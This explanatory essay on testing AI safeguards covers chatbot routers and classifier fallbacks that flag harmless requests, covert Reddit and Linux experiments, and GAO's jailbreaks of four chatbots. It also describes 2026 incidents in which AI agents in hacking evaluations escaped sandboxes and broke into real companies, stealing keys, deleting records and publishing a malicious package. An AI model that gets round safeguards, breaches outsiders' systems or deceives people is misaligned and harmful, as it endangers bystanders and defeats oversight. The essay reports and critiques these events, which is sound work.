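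OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users are also weak evidence of what caused it. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill in any case, and the figure comes from conversations after August 2025, when GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

### The September router

OpenAI gave some warning of its new safeguard in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. The company explained that ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses which model answers a message. The router sent easy questions to fast models and harder ones to reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as those where the system detected signs of "acute distress", whichever model the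 user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get round them.

In the announcement, OpenAI previewed 120 days of work, to the end of December, which also included parental controls and advice from doctors. The 120 days were a timetable for launching improvements. OpenAI did not describe them as a trial with a fixed end or say what result would lead it to withdraw the router.

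In late September, users noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had "started testing" the router (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The router assessed each message separately, so someone chatting with GPT-4o about a recipe might mention a dead parent, receive one answer from GPT-5, and then return to GPT-4o for the next question.

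ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not notify users when it switched models. Users could not turn the router off. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* adds that OpenAI wanted to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout, so by the company's own account this was a live test. People who had read the 2 September announcement knew that something like this was coming, but not when it would start, whether they were in the test, or how broad the trigger would be.

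The best public evidence of what triggered the router came from a user, Lex, whose *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025) examined 48 exchanges and the technical data showing which model had answered. The model Lex had chosen answered a plain request to condense the previous reply, but the same request went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" when Lex first praised the chatbot and called it "Nexus", a name Lex had given it. Questions about the chatbot's own personality also triggered the switch. The sample came from one critical user with an unusual way of talking to ChatGPT, so it cannot show how often the router misfired for everyone else, but it does show that a message could trigger the router without any sign of distress.

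### What subscribers lost, and why OpenAI overrode their choice

Paying users complained that they had paid to choose their model and that OpenAI was now overriding their choice. One subscriber quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". On OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that support staff had described the switching as a test, and that the more limited answers were affecting ongoing work. Another post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, objected that the change made creative projects inconsistent and left developers unable to trace why the model's behaviour had changed.

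Silently switching models causes real losses. A novelist who has spent months getting a consistent voice from one model can't easily repair a chapter in which another model wrote every emotional scene. Users also can't correct for a switch they don't know about, and they may blame the prompt, the chosen model or themselves. Lex, a user, argued that supplying a different model from the one selected could be deceptive under Australian consumer law, though this was not a court's finding. Some adults found it insulting that a system might treat ordinary affection as a possible crisis.

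OpenAI had a serious reason for overriding people's choice of GPT-4o. It reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The reductions were 39% for other severe mental health problems and 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Choosing GPT-4o for its writing style did not mean choosing worse help during a suicidal crisis. An off switch would also have had a weakness, because the people most attached to GPT-4o, some perhaps unhealthily, would have had the strongest motive to use it.

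This argument is strong for messages that suggest a risk of suicide but weak for messages that compliment the chatbot. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't label each answer with the model that wrote it, which it could have done while keeping the router compulsory. Perhaps a label would make someone in distress feel judged, but the company did not give that as its reason.

Switching a user to another model could hurt them even when the switch was correct. Some users had found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o when it became the default in August, and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. For someone in distress, an abrupt change of tone might feel like rejection, even if the new answer is safer by a clinician's standards. OpenAI did make the switched answers faster on 3 October, when it began sending sensitive messages from non-reasoning models to an updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI said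 this model performed as well on such messages as the slower reasoning model.

### How many harmless messages a distress filter catches

OpenAI gave no false positive rate in its September and October 2025 announcements about the router. In a footnote to its October figures, it explained that to find a useful share of dangerous conversations, a detection system has to "tolerate some false positives". It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

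OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag 450 messages per million correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly, so only about 4% of the flagged messages would contain such signs. Even with a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would wrongly flag about 500 messages for every 450 it flagged correctly.

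Twenty wrong flags for each right one could be acceptable if a wrong flag means one slightly stiffer answer and a missed message might contribute to a death. The burden is greater when the same people are wrongly flagged repeatedly, as someone who writes fiction about grief probably would be. It also grows with the breadth of the policy. If OpenAI meant the router to catch all emotional talk, many of the switches that annoyed users worked as intended, and a more accurate filter would have caught just as many harmless people.

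The benefits are almost as hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in several areas of mental health. But it had also retrained the default model, expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks, so the figure doesn't isolate the router's effect. It also measures whether answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, not whether users felt or fared better. Even the guidelines are open to dispute, as the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

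### Who pays under each design

Every way of handling distressed users leaves some of them, or some other users, worse off than they might have been.

| Design | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|
| No router | Distressed people using GPT-4o, who get worse answers in a crisis |
| Compulsory router | Adults whose harmless messages go to a model they didn't choose |
| Router with an off switch | People who turn it off and later reach a crisis |
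| Randomised test | Distressed people in the holdout group, and harmless users whom the router flags in the test group |

A randomised test would show most clearly whether the router helps, but a larger holdout group would leave more at-risk users without it. If OpenAI had withheld the router from 1% of its 800 million weekly users, the holdout group would have contained 8 million people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 12,000 people in the group would have had such conversations each week without a safeguard that OpenAI had good reason to think would help them.

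OpenAI could have avoided most of that burden by randomising only where it was uncertain. Everyone whose messages suggested suicide or psychosis would get the safer model. Among people with milder messages, such as those about a breakup or loneliness, OpenAI would switch a random subset and ask everyone afterwards which answers had helped. Uncertainty is plausible for this group, because a stricter model might comfort some people and alienate others. A similar comparison could have tested whether a visible label did any harm. OpenAI could have started measuring the filter's false positive rate by running it on past conversations.

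### What became of the router in 2026

OpenAI gradually removed what had made the router so unpopular. On 11 December 2025 it ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This switching had been for difficult questions; sensitive messages had mostly stopped going to reasoning models in October. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so subscribers who had complained that they couldn't stay with the model for a whole conversation could no longer use it in ChatGPT at all. OpenAI's model release notes record no formal end to safety routing.

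OpenAI's later safeguards rely more on the context of a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, such as suicide or violence towards others. In its tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

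This time OpenAI also tested the effect on everyone else. It compared ordinary conversations with and without the summaries and reported no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred. That kind of evidence was missing for the router. But the summaries create a new way for a harmless person to be treated unfairly. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy on average, so some contained mistakes, and a mistake could make the chatbot more cautious with that person in a later, unrelated conversation.

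Routing also spread to other subjects. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns software developers and security professionals that the company may send their requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, if automated systems mistake legitimate work for an attack. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

### Claude Fable 5's visible fallback

In June 2026, Anthropic built a fallback to a weaker model into Claude Fable 5. It resembled ChatGPT's router, except that Anthropic told users about it from the start. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for distillation, the practice of using one model's answers to train a competitor. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares this fallback with ChatGPT's router. The details for Fable 5 come partly from Anthropic's help page *Why Claude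 switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which the company has updated since the launch.

| | ChatGPT's router, autumn 2025 | Fable 5's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a switch | Only if the user asks | A notice, and a label on the answer |
| How long it lasts | One message | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| User's control | None | The user can have the chat pause instead, but can't turn off the check |
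| Published figure | None | Switches in fewer than 5% of sessions |

The 5% figure counts every session with a switch, including those where the classifier was right, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users. If one user in 25 were a biologist, and every biologist's session triggered the fallback and no one else's did, the average would be 4%, but the biologists would rarely get the model they had chosen.

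Early users reported that seemingly harmless prompts triggered the fallback. Silicon Canals relayed tests by journalists in which the question "What are mitochondria" and others about mRNA vaccines and cancer triggered Fable 5's fallback. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported a switch after typing only "Hello" in Anthropic's coding tool. The classifiers read files, memory and search results as well as the user's latest message, which may explain why a greeting could trigger one.

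Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests on purpose, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin lets fewer attacks through and makes it less likely that someone who tricks a classifier will reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

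Safeguards soon interrupted programmers more often. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic considered the method minor and said it had given attackers nothing unique to Fable 5, because the company found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier before restoring access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

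Anthropic at first hid from users the safeguard that limited using Claude Fable 5 to build advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same kind of work while limiting everyone else.

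*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which shows a conflict between openness and accuracy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and wrongly flag very few people. But each of them would be harmed more, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may build on it. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

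Users who can see that their request went to an older model can rephrase it, complain or take the work elsewhere, but they still lose the newer model's capability. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers were so effective at sending such work to the older model. Security professionals therefore lost most of the new model's advantage. In August, after narrowing its biology classifier, Anthropic still described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

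Anthropic has tried to reduce these losses through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which let some legitimate professionals use capabilities that the general safeguards block. Applicants must spend time proving who they are and what they do, which may be harder for a student or an independent researcher than for an employee of a well-known laboratory.

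## Covert tests by outside researchers: Reddit and the Linux kernel

OpenAI and Anthropic tested their safeguards on their own customers, who had at least accepted terms of service and could complain to the company or leave. Outside researchers who run covert tests have no such relationship with their subjects. In two well-known examples, one team of university researchers posted AI-written arguments on Reddit, and another sent deliberately flawed code to the developers who maintain Linux. Both teams wanted to know whether a community could withstand an attack, and they left its members with a lot of work.

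### AI debaters on r/changemyview

Reddit is made up of thousands of forums, called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview (CMV), which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The deltas give researchers a rough public record of who persuaded whom.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts compete for deltas without telling anyone. The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a mostly automatic procedure. Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing recent events, and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions:

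- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- Community aligned: the team used a model that it had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

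| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference to persuasiveness. The personalised and generic results are one percentage point apart, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

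The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the average AI success rate would have been about 7% instead of about 15%, although the human rate might also fall if the team counted it the same way. Human users also choose which posts to answer and may write only one line, whereas the AI accounts always posted the best of 16 attempts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the team did not control for other bots, so some of the users its accounts persuaded may have been AI too. A delta also records only a public concession and doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

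The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggests that networks of AI accounts could therefore blend into online communities. However, Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts before the experiment became public. The subreddit's rules also seem to have discouraged members from calling each other fake, since the moderators had to explain that the usual rule did not apply to discussions of the experiment.

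### Invented lives

In their notice telling members about the experiment, the moderators (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*) listed some of the identities the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment described, in the first person, being the victim of statutory rape at 15. Another accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The researchers replied on Reddit that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

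Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. In June 2026 Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed published an analysis of it, *How Far Did They Go?*, which shows that the accounts routinely used invented identities. The archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, fewer than the "more than 1,700" in early news reports such as The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

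Jaidka and Ahmed had an AI model label the tactics in each comment, and people checked samples of the labels. In 43% of comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a past trauma. 46% referred to a social group or personal characteristic on the other side of the argument, such as age, religion or politics. Nearly two-thirds appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have, and three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or studies. The accounts disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93% of comments, but also conceded something in 73%.

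The analysis also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common, found in 44% of comments, was a vivid example used as evidence of how often something happens. Two people checked 400 of these labels and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same 400 cases to improve the model's instructions.

Earlier studies of human arguments on the subreddit had found that most comments contained no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. They also studied only the text of the comments, so their results don't show which tactics won deltas. Still, their counts are hard to reconcile with the Zurich team's assurance that a researcher had checked every comment. Either the reviewer missed hundreds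 of false personal claims or, more likely, did not consider them harmful.

### The ethics committee's advice

The draft states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* gives the university's less favourable account, in which the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not legally binding. The researchers went ahead without informing participants, on a subreddit whose rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

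According to the moderators, the committee had also reviewed a different design, in which the AI would make arguments based on people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

The researchers' prompt for profiling posters also falsely told the AI model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it should not worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams interpret this as an attempt to get around the models' safeguards. If so, the team recognised that consent was important enough that a model might refuse the task without it.

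The researchers wrote to the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The abstract of *How Far Did They Go?* describes the experiment as halted after a backlash, but the paper's chronology puts its end before the moderators knew about it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologise, advise against publication and require moderators' permission for such studies in future. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

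The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

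### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and maintainers read each patch before deciding whether to accept it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could get a security flaw past the maintainers, so they sent what they called "hypocrite commits", patches that appear to improve the code but introduce a weakness. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of the kernel.

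The researchers said their university's ethics board had decided this was not human-subjects research, on the grounds that it examined the process for handling patches, not the behaviour of individuals. That reasoning fits the Common Rule's narrow definition of a human subject, but it describes the experiment less accurately, because the process consisted of people reading code and the experiment could work only if it deceived them.

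The dispute became public in April 2021, after new patches from the university made maintainers suspect the team had started again. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* reports that on 20 April the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and began re-reviewing all its earlier contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* notes that the ban covered the entire University of Minnesota system, so it also shut out students and staff who had nothing to do with the study.

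The university had sent nearly 400 bug-fix patches since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. If rechecking each patch took 15 minutes, the whole set would take about 100 hours, and ruling out a subtle flaw can take much longer. Two days after the ban, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which speaks for kernel developers, said that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). The maintainers still had to recheck them because they could no longer trust the university to say which patches were genuine.

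In its final statement, *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (University of Minnesota, 2021), the team told the board about a visiting student who had sent four patches from a personal account. Even a full search of the university's email addresses would have missed these patches. The team also apologised for the "extra work" that its "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

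One of the Linux Foundation's conditions for lifting the ban was that the university's future ethics reviews of experiments on people should normally ensure consent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The advisory board also recommended an internal review process for patches. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes the board's plan to write a guide to good practice together with researchers.

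### The case for deceiving people

Neither team could have measured the threat with a fully disclosed test. If the Zurich accounts had been labelled as AI, the researchers would have learned how people respond to labelled AI, but a propagandist wouldn't use a label. Maintainers who knew flawed patches were due that week would have read every patch more carefully than usual. Laboratory studies don't solve this, because paid participants know they are being watched and may not care about the subject.

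Real attackers don't ask permission, so a community that can't detect AI accounts or malicious code is already in danger. It may be better off if the first person to exploit the weakness is a researcher who checks each message and discloses the test afterwards. The Zurich team also pointed out that people come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their views. The moderators have said they would have refused permission, so defenders of the study can claim that the researchers could only have got their results on this subreddit through deception.

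This is a serious argument, but it supports less secrecy than either team used. A test of code review requires only that the reviewers not know which patches are fake. The Minnesota team could have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission and given them a list of the flawed patches. Ordinary reviewers would have been just as unprepared, the senior developers could have blocked any flawed patch that got through, and nobody would have needed to recheck hundreds of old patches to find the fakes. If the senior developers had refused, the researchers could have paid maintainers to review a mixture of sound and flawed patches outside the real project, or studied how past security flaws had got through review.

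On Reddit, members could have consented to a kind of deception without knowing when it would happen. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) took this idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that a society can agree to secret war plans in general without approving each one. A willing forum might agree that some accounts would be AI during the next year. Members would be a little more suspicious at first, but probably not for the whole year. The r/changemyview moderators would presumably still have refused, though they told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and pointed to a list of studies the subreddit had taken part in.

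OpenAI had already studied persuasion using the same subreddit without posting there. It used a downloaded copy of the discussions and recruited testers to judge the replies. This is safer but answers a slightly different question, because a tester who rates a reply to a stranger's post is not defending their own opinion. The Zurich experiment had the advantage of testing people on their own opinions, but it is doubtful that this was worth much, given how little a delta shows and how many posts the team discarded.

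Even if the team had to hide that the accounts were AI, it did not have to let them pose as rape survivors. The researchers could have tested that tactic separately on volunteers who knew that some of what they read might be false. This would have addressed the possible objection that real propagandists invent such identities, so a test without them would understate the danger. The researchers could also have dropped the profiling, or at least submitted the changed design to the ethics committee.

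### Harm to a community

The work of dealing with the Zurich experiment fell first to the moderators, who are volunteers. They spent more than a month arguing with the researchers, filed a complaint, wrote a long explanation for members, locked the AI accounts' comments and oversaw a discussion that drew about 1,500 replies. Their demands to the university did not include payment. Many kernel developers, by contrast, work on Linux for an employer, so companies paid for part of the time spent rechecking Minnesota's patches.

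Lost trust is harder to measure. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked about r/changemyview: "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" The subreddit depends on people admitting to strangers that they were wrong. People who suspect the stranger is a bot have less reason to do so, or to describe a painful experience in reply.

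Even if everyone whose posts the AI accounts answered had signed a consent form, the comments would still have deceived everyone else who read the thread or joined in. They would also still have made it easier to dismiss genuine rape survivors' stories as invented. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, counts the groups the AI impersonated among those harmed. It also includes other researchers, because companies use such scandals to justify restricting outside research. None of these people could have protected themselves by refusing to take part. Only the community as a whole could have refused, through its moderators or rules, and r/changemyview already had a rule against undisclosed AI.

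Another reader of Retraction Watch objected that the experiment broke only misplaced trust, because bots were on Reddit anyway. This is partly right. People who know that AI can imitate a survivor are better able to judge what they read, and maintainers who know that a helpful-looking patch can hide a flaw may review more carefully. But the researchers could have warned both communities without adding to the problem. People can also become less trusting without judging any better, as the maintainers found when they had to treat honest patches as suspect.

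### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests that used deception against companies' safeguards rather than a community's members. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine malicious uses of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators chose the four most-used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. In one, they sought help with a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and in the other, with an attack on the electrical grid.

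All four platforms produced information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. The information was not new, according to GAO's summary, but the platforms assembled in hours a plan that might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

The companies did not consent to being tested, and warning them would have spoiled the result, just as warning the maintainers would have. But no ordinary user received a worse answer or argued with a fake person. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as inexperienced members of the public only to the chatbots, and they later bought subscriptions to three of the services. The burden fell mainly on GAO and on four companies that profit from the products.

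GAO also took care to avoid harming bystanders. It consulted experts about which parts of the plans it could safely check. Brinsa reports that investigators visited suggested locations and photographed materials but built no device. GAO removed details that could help an attacker before publishing. After the tests, it interviewed company officials, shared its findings with the companies that asked, and printed their comments. The Linux maintainers and Reddit users had no comparable chance to respond before the researchers wrote up their results.

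GAO ran one test per platform, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes, so the results can't show how often each safeguard fails. GAO also withheld which platform produced which plan. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI told GAO that only three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That is consistent with GAO's finding, because someone could assemble a dangerous plan from many answers that each look acceptable.

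GAO could avoid deceiving ordinary users because it was testing what a product would produce. The Zurich team mainly wanted to know how people would react, which GAO's method could not have shown. But without posting on Reddit, the team could still have shown that commercial models will profile a stranger when falsely told that the person has consented, and will invent a rape survivor's testimony to win an argument.

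## AI hacking tests that reached real companies in 2026

The GAO investigators tested finished chatbots with their safeguards on. AI developers also test how well their models can hack, usually before release and with some safeguards off. These tests should stay inside the developer's own computers, but in 2026 several went beyond them, and models broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing.

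### Why developers switch safeguards off

Developers need to know how well a model can hack before they can decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tasks, to test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a mock network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag.

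OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its released products, because with these filters on, a low score could mean either that the model can't hack or that a filter stopped it. The difference matters because filters fail, as GAO investigators showed by getting past the safeguards of all four chatbots. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the same reason for leaving its filters off, and adds that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

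This is a good reason to let a model attempt the task, but not to leave it unwatched. A developer could run a classifier in shadow mode, where it would block nothing but alert a person when a model contacts a system outside the exercise. The score would still reflect the model's full ability until someone stopped it. Both companies have since said that safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour described below.

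### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people, runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer themselves. The agents got out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

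The agents obtained keys to Hugging Face's internal systems, some internal data and four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. One agent also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and did not look for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A criminal with the same access could have done much more damage.

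OpenAI's agents also used someone's account at an unnamed company to store stolen material, and took over an application belonging to a customer of the hosting company Modal. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 28 July OpenAI had found four services besides Hugging Face that its agents had breached. Later disclosures added a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes free software, and attacks on Australian government websites.

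OpenAI's report also shows how many warnings came first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in a research run reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and shuts the server down |
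| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start reaching the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
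| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

In OpenAI's defence, it had closed the hole it knew about before it restarted the tests, and the agents then found a new one. The managers responsible for security incidents did not yet know how much the agents had communicated with one another. But OpenAI had twice seen agents get past limits it had set, and it resumed the tests two days after finding the second case. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

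The usual argument for these tests, that they make a release safer, is also weaker here than it first appeared. OpenAI initially blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report describes the second model, which did most of the damage, as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Testing the prototype could still teach OpenAI about future models and about risks to its own systems, but it could not make a release safer, because nobody outside the company was going to use that model.

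### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found three incidents within two days, informed the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July.

All three came from exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that designs hacking tests. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

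The July search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task |
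| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems ran, and then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real |

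The harmful package was on PyPI, the public library from which most software written in Python is installed, for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. They might never have found out without Anthropic's review, and victims of other developers' unreviewed tests may never find out.

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which had apparently mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

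The models treated real companies as part of a test, and the instructions had encouraged this by telling them that nothing was real. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave too well in a test, but here, believing they were in a test made the models more dangerous. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are better, but bystanders' safety should not depend on a model guessing correctly whether a target is real.

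Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

### Internet access by mistake and by choice

Anthropic did not mean to give its models internet access. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its own testing. AISI reported that incident, and Anthropic's September assessment does not cover it.

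OpenAI also allowed limited internet access in some of its research. In May, agents with this access found login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them to create material on the site. The incident shows that a model can misuse strangers' accounts even when its internet connection works as designed. OpenAI has found no evidence that the incident was connected to the July attack.

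Testers who intend to keep a test offline have a duty to outsiders to make sure it can't reach the internet. They should check every possible connection before the test begins and monitor the test while it runs. Anthropic acknowledges that both steps would have helped reveal its error sooner. If this isolation fails, the tester should stop the test, search earlier runs for the same fault, tell the victims quickly and help them repair the damage. Hiring a specialist firm doesn't remove these duties, since the victims have no say in who builds the test. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

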